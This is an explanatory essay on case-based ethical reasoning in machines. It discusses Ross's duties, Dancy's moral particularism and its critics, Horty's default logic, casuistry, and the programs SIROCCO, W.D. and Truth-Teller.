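# Case-Based Ethical Reasoning in Machines: Moral Particularism, SIROCCO and W.D.

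## What it means to decide from cases

Case-based ethical reasoning is one way to build a machine that takes moral considerations into account. The program compares a new problem with ones people have already judged, and uses those judgements to reach, or at least suggest, an answer. Two early programs are the best known. SIROCCO retrieves past decisions in engineering ethics and the rules applied in them, and W.D. learns from cases how to balance the moral duties that the British philosopher W. D. Ross listed. The roboticist Ronald Arkin later gave case-based reasoning a limited part in his design for armed robots.

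Ross (1930) gives an example in *The Right and the Good* that makes a good test problem. Somebody has promised to meet a friend for some trivial purpose, and on the way comes upon an accident whose victims need help. Stopping means breaking the promise. Ross had no doubt that stopping is right, but he wanted to know why.

Someone who decides by rules needs a rule that settles the case. On Kant's view, as Ross presents it, the duty to keep promises allows no exception for a duty such as relieving distress, so someone on the way to keep a promise walks past a person in distress. G. E. Moore's single rule was instead to produce the most good, so a follower of Moore stops to help. But that follower would also break a promise when nobody was in distress, if breaking it did slightly more good than keeping it, and Ross thought this plainly wrong.

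Someone who weighs duties sees two here, one to the friend and one to the victims, and judges which is more pressing. The outweighed duty remains. Ross observes that a person who rightly breaks a promise still feels compunction and still ought to make it up to the friend somehow.

Someone who reasons from past cases starts with what people decided before. Suppose she knows of two cases (both invented here). A man skipped lunch with a friend to help a neighbour start her car, and everyone agreed that he did right. A nurse walked off her shift to help at a road crash, and her hospital decided that she did wrong, because her patients depended on her. The new promise is about as trivial as the lunch, and the new emergency is about as serious as the crash. The reasoner has to decide which earlier case the new one resembles more. She will probably choose the lunch, and note that the reason for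 breaking the promise is stronger this time.

### Machine ethics and moral principles

Machine ethics is the attempt to build machines that take ethical considerations into account in their decisions or advice. In *Automating Moral Reasoning*, Slavkovik (2022) distinguishes moral decisions from ordinary ones by whether the decision-maker considers others' objectives, preferences and constraints as well as its own. Early advocates of the field wanted such machines for practical reasons. In *Machine Ethics*, Anderson and Anderson (2007) pointed out that machines' actions already had ethical consequences, which would grow as machines did more, and mentioned a South Korean plan to put a robot in every home by 2010.

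A machine can behave well without doing any moral reasoning. *Computational Machine Ethics* (Zhong, Song and colleagues, 2025) surveys the field using the philosopher James Moor's distinction between implicit and explicit ethical agents. A cash machine is an implicit agent. It should handle people's money honestly, but its programmers made it count accurately rather than encoding honesty in it. An explicit agent represents ethical principles or theories and uses them to work out what to do, much as a chess program represents the board and computes a move. SIROCCO and W.D. are explicit agents, as are most of their rivals.

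Most of those rivals rest on generalism, the view that moral judgement depends on general principles. These principles can be exceptionless or contributory. An exceptionless principle settles the verdict whenever it applies. For example, it might hold that any act that breaks a promise is wrong. A contributory principle settles only whether a feature counts for or against an act. On a contributory principle, breaking a promise might always count against an act, but other features may count for it, and the verdict depends on all of them together.

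Ross compared contributory principles to gravitation. Each body that attracts a planet gives it a tendency to move in some direction, and the planet's actual motion depends on every force acting on it. Nobody concludes that the law of gravitation has exceptions because a planet fails to move straight towards one particular neighbour. In the same way, the duty to keep promises can hold without exception as a tendency even though breaking a promise is sometimes right. (He was careful to add that the moral relation, unlike the physical one, is not a causal influence.)

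In machine ethics, a case-based approach means reasoning from stored or learned past cases. The term describes how a program reaches its answers. It leaves open whether principles exist, and a case-based program can contain many of them.

### Two senses of "particularism"

The term "particularism" can confuse here because machine-ethics authors often use it for any method that works from cases. One of them is Arkin, who runs the Mobile Robot Lab at the Georgia Institute of Technology. MountainRunner's *Implementation of ethical controls on robots* (2007) announced his report on a control system meant to keep a robot's lethal actions within the laws of war and the rules of engagement (the military orders that state when, where and against whom force may be used). For an engineer choosing a method for such a system, "generalism or particularism?" means roughly "rules or cases?".

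Philosophers mean something much stronger. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* defines moral particularism as the view that moral principles do not in any way determine the moral status of an action, which depends instead on how the relevant features combine in the particular situation. The main motive for the view is the familiar experience that principles have exceptions, and that those exceptions have exceptions of their own. Jonathan Dancy, its best-known defender, applies the view to thought as well as action, holding that sound moral judgement does not depend on a supply of moral principles, even contributory ones.

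Moral particularism and case-based reasoning don't imply each other. SIROCCO searches past cases but returns numbered rules from a code of ethics, which fits poorly with particularism. A particularist could also think that comparing a new case with stored ones is a poor way to judge it. So the success of a case-based program is not by itself evidence for Dancy's particularism, and refuting Dancy would not show that such programs fail.

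Zhong and colleagues present particularism and case-based reasoning separately. They describe particularists as treating every ethical theory as a rule of thumb and evaluating each situation on its own, and they list case-based reasoning elsewhere, as a technique alongside supervised learning and reinforcement learning. Their table of where programs get their moral guidance puts work by Bruce McLaren, SIROCCO's designer, under examples from experts. It puts the Andersons' 2005 work under rules, in the row for Ross's duties, and Arkin's work under rules as well, although both made some use of cases. Whether a program is classed under rules or cases depends on which part of it one looks at.

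From here on, "moral particularism" is the philosophers' thesis and nothing else, and the method of the programmers goes by the name "case-based approach".

### Ross's seven duties

The notion of a prima facie duty is, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William David Ross* (2010), the most innovative element of Ross's theory. It is a duty that binds unless a weightier one overrides it in the situation. Ross regretted the phrase, since "prima facie" suggests a first impression that may turn out to be illusory, and he meant a real feature of the situation. Ross offered this list, without claiming that it was complete or final:

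- fidelity, which covers keeping promises and also the implicit promise not to lie;
- reparation for a wrong one has done;
- gratitude for what others have done for one;
- justice, in the sense of preventing or upsetting a distribution of happiness that does not match people's merit;
- beneficence, or improving the condition of others;
- self-improvement in virtue or intelligence;
- non-maleficence, or not injuring others.

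Ross thought the duty not to injure people was more binding than the duty to do them good, which is why hardly anyone would approve of killing one person to keep another alive. The duties to keep promises, make reparation and show gratitude also carry what he called a great deal of stringency. Beyond such remarks, he thought no general rules could be given for how the duties compare.

The obvious candidate for a rule is Moore's, which is to choose the act that produces the most good. Ross tested it with a case in which keeping a promise to A would produce 1,000 units of good, and breaking it would let the promiser produce 1,001 units for B, who has no promise. Moore's follower must break the promise for the sake of one unit. A utilitarian may answer that the sums are incomplete, because keeping promises strengthens people's trust in one another and breaking them weakens it. If the gain in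 trust is $x$ and the loss is $y$, keeping the promise is worth $1000+x$ and breaking it only $1001-y$, so the promiser should keep it. Ross replied by raising the benefit to B to $1000+x+y+z$, where $z$ can be as small as one likes. After subtracting the lost trust $y$, breaking the promise is worth $1000+x+z$, so the utilitarian must still break it for a gain of only $z$. Yet Ross also held that a much greater disparity would justify breaking the promise. He did not say how much greater, and it is hard to see how he could have.

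Ross's deeper reason is that an act is prima facie right because of one component, such as its fulfilling a promise, but actually right because of its whole nature, including everything that counts for or against it. He held that the general principles are self-evident, like mathematical axioms, but that no principle leads from them to a verdict on a particular act. He compared reaching that verdict to judging a poem, which may be beautiful in some respects and not in others, and whose overall beauty nobody calculates from the parts. Critics objected that this left people with no principle for finding their duty. Ross answered that Moore's followers were no better off, because they too must fall back on mere opinion when choosing between, for example, some knowledge and some pleasure.

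Ross described the right act as the one with the greatest balance of prima facie rightness over prima facie wrongness, but he gave no way to compute that balance. W.D. is an attempt to fill this gap. For the final verdict, Ross quoted Aristotle's remark that the decision rests with perception. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* cites the same passage as a reason for calling Aristotle the "forefather" of particularism, which shows how close a generalist who accepts only contributory principles can come to particularism.

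In Ross's account, people learn the principles from particular cases. A child finds that two matches and two matches make four, then that two balls and two balls on a wire make four, and eventually grasps that two and two make four. Likewise, Ross thought, people see that it is prima facie right to keep this promise, then that one, and only later that this rightness belongs to the nature of promises. On this account, a person learns from past cases that promises count, but doesn't learn a rule she could write down for how much they count.

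### How a program reasons from cases

Case-based reasoning is a general computing technique used for fault diagnosis, design and legal argument as well as ethics. Agnar Aamodt and Enric Plaza gave the standard description of it in 1994, as a cycle of four steps. The program first retrieves one or more stored cases that resemble the new problem. It then reuses what they contain, usually by adapting their solution. Next, a person or a test checks the proposed solution and revises it. Finally, the program retains the new case and its revised solution, so the case base (the store of past cases) grows with use.

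Retrieval needs a measure of similarity. A common one scores each feature of a case between 0 and 1, compares the new case $a$ with a stored case $b$ feature by feature, and takes a weighted sum:

$$S(a,b)=\sum_i w_i\,(1-|a_i-b_i|)$$

The weights $w_i$ add up to 1. With only two features from the accident story, the importance of the promise and the seriousness of the need, the new case might score 0.1 and 0.9, the skipped lunch 0.1 and 0.3, and the nurse's shift 0.7 and 0.9. With equal weights, both old cases have a similarity of 0.7 to the new one. If the designer believes that need matters more than promises and raises the weight on need to 0.6, the similarity becomes 0.76 for the nurse's case and 0.64 for the lunch. The program then retrieves the nurse's case, reuses her hospital's verdict, and advises walking past the accident.

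This is the opposite of what the designer wanted. A weight in a similarity measure sets how much a feature counts in deciding which cases are alike, whereas Ross's "more pressing" describes how strongly a feature counts for or against an act. Real systems use richer comparisons than this toy example, and the revision step is meant to catch such mistakes, but someone still has to notice that the answer is wrong.

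Rissland (2006) argued that AI needed a better understanding of the different kinds of similarity and when each is appropriate. She also insisted that an intelligent system must explain its answers, not just classify instances. Case-based programs have a natural advantage here because they can show users the earlier case they relied on. A user can then object that the cases differ because the nurse had patients and the man on his way to meet a friend did not.

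### Casuistry

People reasoned like this long before computers. Casuistry settles a doubtful moral question by comparing it with clear ones, and Catholic theologians practised it on a large scale in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries. Pascal mocked the Jesuit version in his *Provincial Letters* of 1656–57 as a supply of excuses for sinners, and the word has been more or less an insult ever since. Albert Jonsen and Stephen Toulmin defended the method in *The Abuse of Casuistry* (1988). Both had worked in the 1970s with the US commission that drew up ethical guidance for research on human subjects. They reported that its members often agreed on which kinds of experiment to allow while disagreeing about the principles that justified them.

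The casuist, as they describe him, starts from a paradigm, a case so clear that nobody seriously disputes it, and then changes the circumstances a little at a time. Lending at interest was a standard topic. Charging a neighbour in distress for a loan was clearly wrong. Investing in a merchant's voyage, with a share of both the risk and the profit, looked clearly different. Theologians classified the doubtful contracts of their day by asking which of these two cases each contract resembled more closely, and why.

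Casuistry resembles retrieval and reuse, but a casuist has to argue that two cases are similar, whereas a program computes their similarity. Casuists also use maxims, which are short general rules such as the one against exploiting a neighbour's need. A paradigm case is clear partly because some maxim so obviously fits it. Casuistry therefore gives cases a large role, but it isn't moral particularism in the strong sense.

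### Four views of what a past case can do

Philosophers and programmers who take cases seriously disagree about what the cases are for. In Dancy's moral particularism, experience of earlier cases can help a person see what matters in a new one, but it gives her no principle that she must apply. Remembering the skipped lunch may help her see the accident correctly, but a reason for leaving in the earlier case may be no reason at all in this one.

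In McLaren's work on SIROCCO, cases have a more modest role, which is to connect the abstract words of existing rules to facts. A code of ethics may tell engineers to put public safety first, but an engineer who fully accepts that rule may still not know whether it requires her to report a particular crack in a beam. Similarly, a rule that excuses a broken promise "in an emergency" means little until somebody has decided whether a flat car battery is one.

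The Andersons, who designed W.D. with Chris Armen, take the duties as given and seek a way to balance them. Ross left that balancing to perception. W.D. infers the balance from cases in which the right answer is already known, so verdicts on the lunch and nurse cases become evidence of how much fidelity weighs against beneficence.

On the remaining view, which comes from the study of legal precedent, past cases limit what one may decide next. Someone who approved of missing a lunch to start a neighbour's car cannot consistently condemn a person for missing an equally trivial appointment to help accident victims, unless she can point to some other difference between the two cases. This view requires agreement about which way each feature counts, but no similarity score or numerical weights for the duties. It also leaves many new cases open, since deciding that one may miss a lunch to help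 someone does not settle whether one may miss a wedding to do so.

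## Moral particularism: judging without principles

Dancy thinks that how a feature counts morally can change from one case to the next, so he gives past cases less authority than almost anyone else who takes them seriously. He set out this position most fully in *Ethics Without Principles* (2004). Lacewing observes in a review of the book that Dancy attacks the claim that moral thought needs a supply of principles, and also asks why anyone who had considered it would be tempted to believe it.

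Chappell (2005), in *Ethics without Principles*, another review of the book, complained that a surprising number of writers reduce particularism to the advice that details matter, or that nobody should reach moral decisions mechanically. Particularism claims more than this, since Ross would have agreed with both. Dancy's position doesn't require every moral principle to be false, and his encyclopedia entry on moral particularism allows that some may be true. But in his view a perfect moral judge would need far more than a grasp of principles and the skill to apply them. Principles would be crutches for her at best, and relying on them might lead her into mistakes.

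### The argument from holism

Dancy starts from the holism of reasons, the claim that a feature which is a reason in one case may be no reason at all in another, or a reason on the other side. A review in the TLS reports his name for the opposite picture, the "kitchen-scales model". On that model a reason keeps its weight wherever it turns up, as a bag of flour does, and the judge adds up the bags on each side. His argument runs roughly as follows:

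1. Reasons for belief are holistic.
2. Ordinary, non-moral reasons for action are holistic too.
3. Moral reasons work like other reasons, unless somebody can show why they should be different.
4. So moral reasons are holistic.
5. A moral principle names a feature that makes the same difference wherever it occurs.
6. Moral reasons can do their work without being regular in that way, so moral thought does not depend on a supply of such principles.

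In Dancy's example about belief, something in front of him looks red, which is normally a reason to believe that it is red. But if he also believes that he has taken a drug that makes blue things look red and red things look blue, the red appearance is a reason to believe that the thing is blue. The appearance then gives no support at all to "red", which is different from giving support that stronger evidence outweighs.

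His example of a reason for action comes from the law. An act's illegality is usually a reason not to do it, but when a law interferes in a part of private life that it should not govern, the illegality can be a reason to do the act as a protest.

Dancy acknowledges that the step from these examples to morality is only a presumption. Nobody can say with confidence which reasons are moral, so he thinks it would be odd if moral and non-moral reasons followed quite different logics.

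Dancy's best-known moral example, from the earlier book *Moral Reasons* (1993), concerns a man who borrows a book from a friend. This is normally a reason to give it back to her, but he then discovers that she stole it from the library. Dancy thinks the man now has no reason at all to return it to her, rather than some reason that is outweighed by a stronger reason to take it to the library. Ross treats his own example differently. When his promiser stops at the accident, the promise still counts, and he owes his friend something for breaking it, whereas Dancy's borrower owes his friend nothing for not returning the book to her.

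In *Ethics without Reasons?* (2007), Roger Crisp objects that Dancy's examples are of non-ultimate reasons. Perhaps the borrower's ultimate reason was to respect people's property, which always favours returning the book to its owner, whether that is the friend or the library. Crisp adds that some principles are hard to see as varying, for instance that causing suffering to a non-rational being always counts against an act.

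Crisp had earlier proposed that the virtues supply the fixed reasons, so that an act's being honest or thoughtful always counts in its favour. Dancy had replied that wiping a torturer's brow may be considerate, but that this is no reason to do it. It looks harder for him to deny that the suffering of animals always counts against an act. He can perhaps accept that exception, since he allows that there may be some invariant reasons and denies only that morality needs a suitable supply of them. But in Cullity and Holton's *Particularism and Moral Theory* (2002), Cullity points out that someone who thinks some features always count the same way cannot defend the variability of the others by saying that all reasons vary.

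### Favourers, enablers and intensifiers

A generalist who accepts the counterexamples can still try to repair the principle. If having promised is not always a reason, perhaps having promised to do something that isn't immoral always is. If somebody extracted the promise by threats, the generalist adds a clause about duress. Dancy sees no obvious end to these additions, although he grants that critics may run out of new counterexamples. His main objection is that the added clauses play a different role from the reason they are added to.

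*Ethics Without Principles* makes the point with a short example of practical reasoning: I promised to do it; my promise was not forced; I am able to do it; there is no greater reason not to do it; so I do it. Only the promise favours the act. The absence of force is an enabler, a condition without which the promise would not be a reason, but it is not itself a reason to keep the promise. Ability is a more general enabler, since it bears on any reason to act. The claim that there is no greater reason against the act is a judgement about the other considerations and doesn't add to them.

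Dancy applies the same distinction to belief in an interview, 3:16 AM's *ethics without principles*. Detectives find the gun in the butler's cupboard, which is a reason to think him guilty. Nothing suggests that somebody planted it for them to find. This is not further evidence against the butler, but if the gun had looked planted, finding it there would have been a reason to think him innocent.

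An intensifier makes an existing reason stronger. Suppose a woman is in trouble and I am the only other person around. Her need is my reason to help, and my being the only one there strengthens that reason, though it would give me no reason to act if she were fine. Dancy also recognises attenuators, which weaken a reason, and disablers, which stop it from being a reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates several such effects with a joke. An audience that will appreciate the joke enables its funniness to be a reason for telling it, and an unduly sombre mood intensifies that reason. If the joke is also offensive, its funniness may be no reason to tell it.

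Holism depends on these distinctions. If the full reason to return the book is that I borrowed it from her, she owned it, and she still wants it, then that reason may well count the same way every time. Several philosophers, including Crisp and Joseph Raz, have proposed whole reasons of this sort. One worry is that such large bundles of facts seldom recur, and another is that people hardly ever seem to act on them. A man who is asked why he is returning a book says that he borrowed it, without mentioning that its owner is still alive.

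### Principles that contain their own conditions

Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge, in *Principled Ethics* (2006), accept holism for the sake of argument but deny that particularism follows. Take the principle that pleasure is a reason for an act if and only if the pleasure is not sadistic. Pleasure then counts in favour of a picnic but not of tormenting a bear. Whether pleasure is a reason varies from case to case, as holism requires, yet the principle has no exceptions. They read Kant in a similar way. A person's happiness counts in favour of an act when pursuing it is consistent with the categorical imperative, and otherwise counts for nothing.

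Schroeder (2007), in *a matter of principle*, a critical notice of Dancy's book and theirs, makes the logical point in general terms. For any feature, one can in principle sort all possible cases into those where it is a reason for an act, a reason against it, or no reason at all. Holism is true of that feature if more than one group has members. Even then, a statement of the sorting is an exceptionless generalisation, and possibly a simple one.

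McKeever and Ridge are right about the logic, and Dancy has more or less said so. He admits in the 2004 book that he had sometimes been "rash enough" to claim that holism makes moral principles impossible. His weaker claim is that, given holism, any true principles would be "cosmic accidents", because reasons would not need to behave in a way anyone could codify. McKeever and Ridge answer that this depends on what goodness is. If being good just *is* being non-malicious pleasure, a principle connecting the two is no accident. Their reply is fair, but it uses an identity that no particularist is likely to grant, and they offer it only as an illustration.

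So holism doesn't rule out principles, but it may help to show that people can manage without them, which is all Dancy's considered position requires. The man with the stolen book can see where it should go without a complete list of the ways a borrower's obligation lapses.

Schroeder thinks that Dancy is really arguing against a particular theory of how reasons get their force. According to this theory, which Schroeder traces to Ross, there can be reasons only if some things are reasons in their own right, whatever the circumstances, and all other reasons derive from them. Holism is decent evidence against this theory, but not against other kinds of general moral theory. For example, someone who believes that every wrong act is wrong because God forbade it has a completely general theory, but need not treat any act as wrong in itself.

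### Could anyone learn morality without a pattern?

The generalist now needs a positive argument that moral thought depends on principles. Jackson, Pettit and Smith (2000) offer one in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* by asking how anyone learns to use words like "right". They begin with an example in which each new piece of descriptive information changes our moral judgement. We judge an act wrong when we learn that it breaks a promise, right when we learn that breaking the promise was necessary to save a life, and wrong again when we learn that many more lives were lost as a result.

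Particularists and generalists both accept that two acts cannot differ morally without differing in some other way, so there must be some function that takes complete descriptions to verdicts. But that function might be a gigantic list of unrelated cases, which nobody would call a principle. Jackson, Pettit and Smith therefore add a premise about learning. People learn moral words from a limited number of examples and then apply them to new cases, usually in ways that other speakers understand. If right acts had nothing in common that a description could capture, no set of examples would prepare a learner for the next case. Learners can apply the words to new cases, so there must be a pattern, and a principle is a statement of that pattern.

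A particularist can accept that there is a pattern but deny that it exists at the descriptive level. On this view, which derives from John McDowell, cruel acts share their cruelty, but someone who lacked that concept and looked only at the physical and psychological facts would see nothing that unites them. This reply is weaker than it seems, because learners still have to pick up the concept from acts they witness or hear described.

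Dancy himself answers by comparing moral concepts with the word "and". A competent speaker knows that "and" can join two statements, but also understands it in "two and two make four", "John and Mary lifted the boulder" and "And what do you think you are doing?" Dancy denies that these uses share a core meaning, or that speakers understand the unusual ones by their likeness to a standard one. In his view, speakers know a range of contributions the word can make. He suggests that someone who understands cruelty similarly knows a range of differences it can make to what one should do, and can recognise new ones. He has also suggested that neural networks might show how this is possible, and Marcello Guarini built some to test this in *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition*.

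The comparison with "and" shows that competence doesn't require a single common element. It seems to me a weaker argument against a complicated pattern. "And" has various uses, but a grammarian could list many of them, and a speaker may follow rules of grammar that she couldn't state.

McKeever and Ridge don't think that moral competence commits anyone to particular principles, but they do argue from practical wisdom. A practically wise person can judge correctly in new circumstances, given full information about them. They argue that she could do this only if there were a limited number of features to check, both as possible reasons and as conditions that might defeat those reasons. Schroeder replied that McKeever and Ridge themselves allow that almost anything can be evidence for almost anything else, and that almost anything can undermine that evidence, yet people still know things. He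 also doubted that rejecting moral scepticism commits anyone to the possibility of a person who judges correctly in *any* new circumstances.

I think these arguments make it likely that moral judgement is quite regular, but none of them shows that the regularities are few or simple enough to write down.

### Horty's default logic

John Horty examined Dancy's argument using default logic, a tool from artificial intelligence for reasoning with rules that hold unless something interferes, such as "birds fly". *Reasons as Defaults* (Horty, 2007) treats a reason as the premise of a default rule that applies in the situation. One rule can outrank another. A rule can also stop another from applying, so that the second rule's premise is no longer a reason.

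The stolen book will do as an example (the rules are made up here). Sam has promised to return a book this evening. Let $B$ stand for "Sam borrowed the book from Ann", $T$ for "Ann stole it from the library" and $E$ for "Sam's mother has fallen ill and needs him this evening". The possible conclusions are $A$, take the book to Ann this evening; $L$, take it to the library; and $H$, stay with his mother. There are four rules:

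$$
\begin{aligned}
\delta_1 &: B \to A\\
\delta_2 &: T \to L\\
\delta_3 &: T \to \mathrm{Out}(\delta_1)\\
\delta_4 &: E \to H
\end{aligned}
$$

$\mathrm{Out}(\delta_1)$ means that rule $\delta_1$ is out of play. Sam can't be in two places at once, and $\delta_4$ has priority over $\delta_1$.

If only $B$ is true, $\delta_1$ applies and Sam should take the book to Ann. If $B$ and $E$ are both true, $\delta_1$ and $\delta_4$ both apply but support incompatible actions, and Sam should follow $\delta_4$ because it has higher priority. $\delta_1$ still applies, so $B$ is still a reason, though an outweighed one. The case is like Ross's accident example, and Sam should ring Ann to apologise.

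If $B$ and $T$ are true, however, $\delta_3$ excludes $\delta_1$ from consideration. $B$ is then no reason for anything, as Dancy says, and the only remaining recommendation is $\delta_2$'s, to take the book to the library. Reaching this conclusion doesn't require deciding whether $\delta_1$ or $\delta_2$ has more weight.

Another rule can cancel the cancelling rule. Suppose the library has since accepted payment from Ann for the missing book, and call this fact $P$. A fifth rule, $P \to \mathrm{Out}(\delta_2)\wedge\mathrm{Out}(\delta_3)$, removes both the reason to go to the library and the rule that cancelled $\delta_1$, so Sam should take the book to Ann after all.

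The fact that Sam borrowed the book was a reason, then no reason, then a reason again, while the rules stayed the same. A thoroughgoing holism about reasons is therefore compatible with general rules, and can result from them. Schroeder reports that Horty's model also handles intensifiers and attenuators. In *Holism, Weight, and Undercutting* (2010), Schroeder argues that particularists have emphasised holism but cannot explain it, whereas a small number of general principles can.

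Dancy's book came out three years before Horty's paper, so the nearest thing to an answer in it is his objection to overgrown principles. Part of that objection fails here. Rule $\delta_1$ remains short, and its premise is just the thing that favours returning the book, with the exceptions kept in separate rules. What survives is the worry about a stopping point. Sam would also have no reason to take the book to Ann if she had given it to him in the meantime, and perhaps none if she meant to burn it in front of its author. Each exception needs its own rule, or a more general rule that covers it, and default logic doesn't guarantee that the list is finite. Horty doesn't need it to be. He has to show only that the inference from holism to particularism fails, and he does. Somebody building a machine is in a worse position, because the machine has only the rules it has been given or has learned.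 (Horty later used related ideas to model how precedents constrain courts.)

### What a past case can show

Suppose a case-based program has stored one case, in which Tom had finished a book he borrowed from Ann and she wanted it back. The verdict was that he should return it. Sam's case matches on these three features but differs on a fourth, because Ann had stolen the book. If the four features are weighted equally, the similarity measure from the previous section gives the two cases a score of 0.75. A program that reuses the old verdict will advise Sam to return the stolen book to Ann.

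The designer might give theft a weight of 0.7 and the other three features 0.1 each, which lowers the similarity to 0.3. This may stop the program from relying on Tom's case, but the lower score doesn't indicate whether the difference strengthens the reason to return the book to Ann or removes it, as the designer knows theft does. Either kind of difference would lower the score by the same amount if it had the same weight.

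The problem is worse if neither description records who owned the book, because the cases then score a perfect 1. People describing Tom's case would probably say that he had borrowed the book and that Ann wanted it back, but wouldn't think to add that she hadn't stolen it. Enablers are easy to leave out because they are normally present and people don't notice them.

Learning from verdicts doesn't by itself remove the difficulty. If a program gives the duty to keep promises a positive weight and adds it to the other duties, it is weighing them as kitchen scales would, and no single weight can make a promise count for nothing in one case and a great deal in another. The designer can let the features interact, or record only promises that really bind. But if only binding promises are recorded, a person has already decided which promises bind, and that was the judgement in dispute.

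Generalists who accept holism have to agree with Dancy that a past verdict does not by itself settle a new case. McKeever and Ridge can say that the verdict settles it when combined with a principle that lists the relevant conditions, and Horty can say the same of a set of defaults. Dancy doubts that there need be any such list. Critics of autonomous weapons have drawn on similar doubts, arguing that nobody can codify the moral judgement that killing requires.

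Dancy suggests a possible middle way. Some features may be default reasons, which count in a certain direction unless something stops them. For example, we need a further explanation when pain isn't bad, but not when it is. An earlier case in which pain mattered would then support at least a presumption that it matters in the next one. Particularists also need default reasons because, if anything can be a reason in a suitable context, the colour of someone's shoelaces seems to be on a level with her pain. McKeever and Ridge call this flattening the moral landscape, and in *Turning on Default Reasons* they argue that the only plausible ways of drawing the default distinction are too thin to prevent it. Even if they are wrong, a presumption is useful only to someone who can tell when it has failed.

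Dancy gives past cases a larger role in moral judgement than his reputation suggests. Critics asked him how an adolescent who sees the importance of tact on one occasion can learn anything from it without extracting a principle, which he regards as the hardest of their questions about rationality. He answers that people learn from experience what to look out for and what sort of relevance a feature can have. They may infer that a feature that mattered in one case might well matter in a new one, and then check whether it does, but they may not infer that it *must* matter. He even allows that sometimes a person could not see the right answer without working towards it from other cases, real or imagined.

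Two people who disagree can use cases in the same way. Each describes a situation that is simpler than the present case, or that differs from it in some important way, and asks the other to consider the present case in light of it. Dancy says they learn "not how things must be here, but how they might very well be". They may still disagree afterwards. Dancy also doesn't think consistency requires anyone to produce a principle before judging two similar cases differently. A particularist might ask only for some reason to distinguish them, and some particularists require only that a relevant difference exist.

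## SIROCCO: past cases that give abstract rules their meaning

Bruce McLaren designed SIROCCO as a doctoral student at the University of Pittsburgh, where he worked with Kevin Ashley, a specialist in computer models of legal argument. Dancy doubts that good judgement needs moral rules, but McLaren started from engineering, a profession that already had written rules, and looked at why engineers who accepted all of them might still not know what to do.

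One of his examples comes from the ethics board of the US National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE). Tenants sued the owner of their apartment building to make him repair various defects. The owner's attorney hired an engineer to inspect the building and testify for the owner. The engineer found serious structural defects that the lawsuit hadn't mentioned, and he believed they put the tenants in immediate danger. He told the attorney, who replied that the engineer had to keep the information confidential because it was part of a lawsuit, and the engineer did so.

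The society's code of ethics requires engineers to hold public safety paramount. If somebody overrules their judgement in circumstances that endanger the public, they must notify the employer or client and "such other authority as may be appropriate". They must also act as faithful agents of their clients, and they may not reveal what they learn in their work without the client's consent, unless the law or the code authorises or requires it.

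McLaren identified four difficulties with rules like these, and the apartment case has all of them. The rules are abstract, so an engineer has to decide whether a particular crack in a wall endangers "public safety". Their conditions are imprecise, so it isn't obvious that the attorney overruled the engineer's judgement when he never disputed that the building was dangerous. The actions they prescribe are vague, since an appropriate authority might be the city's building department or the court hearing the lawsuit, and the provision doesn't mention tenants at all. Finally, the rules conflict, because the engineer can't warn anyone without disclosing what his client wants to keep secret. The exception for disclosures that the code requires doesn't help much, because the engineer is trying to find out whether the code requires this one.

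The board concluded that the engineer's silence was unethical and that he should have told both the tenants and the public authorities. The decision didn't change the wording of the code, but it clarified the code's meaning for engineers by showing, for example, that an attorney's instruction does not excuse silence about a dangerous building.

### Defining a rule by its applications

An intensional definition of a term gives the conditions a thing must meet for the term to apply, while an extensional definition lists the things the term applies to. For example, an intensional definition of "planet of the solar system" sets conditions on a body's orbit, shape and surroundings, and an extensional one names the eight planets.

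An intensional version of the duty to notify might look like this:

$$\forall x\,\big(\mathrm{Overruled}(x)\wedge \mathrm{Danger}(x)\rightarrow \mathrm{MustNotify}(x)\big)$$

If both conditions hold in the apartment case, the conclusion follows logically. But the formula doesn't help decide whether the attorney overruled the engineer. A designer could define "overruled", and would then need to define the words in that definition.

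McLaren and Ashley (2000), in *Assessing Relevance with Extensionally Defined Principles and Cases*, called it nearly impossible in some domains to define principles intensionally so that people can apply them deductively. They had investigated hundreds of professional ethics opinions, and they hypothesised that the decision-makers' explanations had gradually defined the principles extensionally. On this view, what an engineer knows about a provision $c$ is less like a formula than like a growing list:

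$$E(c)=\{(F_1,q_1),(F_2,q_2),\dots,(F_n,q_n)\}$$

Each $q_i$ is an action that the board judged under the provision, and $F_i$ is the set of facts that made the provision relevant. McLaren called this way of tying an abstract rule to facts operationalization. He gave the fullest account of the idea and of SIROCCO in a 2003 article in the journal *Artificial Intelligence*.

Unlike the list of planets, the list of decisions is never complete. A new case is not on it, so somebody has to judge whether it is similar enough to an old one. An extensional definition therefore replaces the problem of interpreting a rule with the problem of recognising similar cases. McLaren thought that a program could help with the second problem.

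McLaren (2011), in *Computational Models of Ethical Reasoning*, went further and overstated the point by writing that tools such as first-order logic, the standard logic of mathematicians, are not applicable to ethical reasoning because its principles are so abstract. Logic can't determine whether a word such as "overruling" fits the facts of a case. But once somebody has decided that the attorney's instruction counts as overruling the engineer, logic can be used to work out what follows, and Horty's default logic can even represent one provision outranking another.

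McLaren also gave two reasons for caution unrelated to logic. First, philosophers don't agree on an ethical theory, and programmers can't implement any of the candidate theories without simplifying assumptions and subjective interpretation. Second, the premises people use to reason about ethics vary, often involve their religious beliefs, and are still poorly understood. A professional board avoids some of this trouble because its members have to apply the same code, even if they disagree about ethical theory.

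### Truth-Teller

Before SIROCCO, McLaren and Ashley built Truth-Teller, a program that compares just two cases at a time. As they explain in *Case-Based Comparative Evaluation in TRUTH-TELLER* (1995), they drew partly on casuistry in medical ethics, particularly a procedure proposed by the ethicist Carson Strong. In Strong's procedure, the reasoner identifies the relevant principles and duties, the available actions, and the ways cases of this type can differ. For each action, she then finds a paradigm case in which that action would be justifiable, and decides which paradigm her own case most resembles. Truth-Teller carries out only the comparison between two cases, and only for dilemmas about whether to tell the truth.

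In one of its cases, a young lawyer named Victor must decide whether to tell a client that he has never handled the kind of complex transaction the client needs. In another, Terry, a children's baseball coach, discovers halfway through the season that his star player is three months over the age limit, and he must decide whether to ignore it.

A person first encodes each case as a network containing the people involved, their relationships, the possible actions, and the reasons for each action. The program has a taxonomy of about 80 relationships and a hierarchy of reasons under four headings: fairness, veracity, producing benefit, and avoiding harm.

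Truth-Teller first aligns the two sets of reasons. Victor's client has a right to know about his inexperience, and the opposing teams are entitled to a game played by the rules. These reasons look quite different, but the program matches them because both fall under fairness. Terry also has a reason to set the children an example of honesty, which the program marks as having no counterpart in Victor's case.

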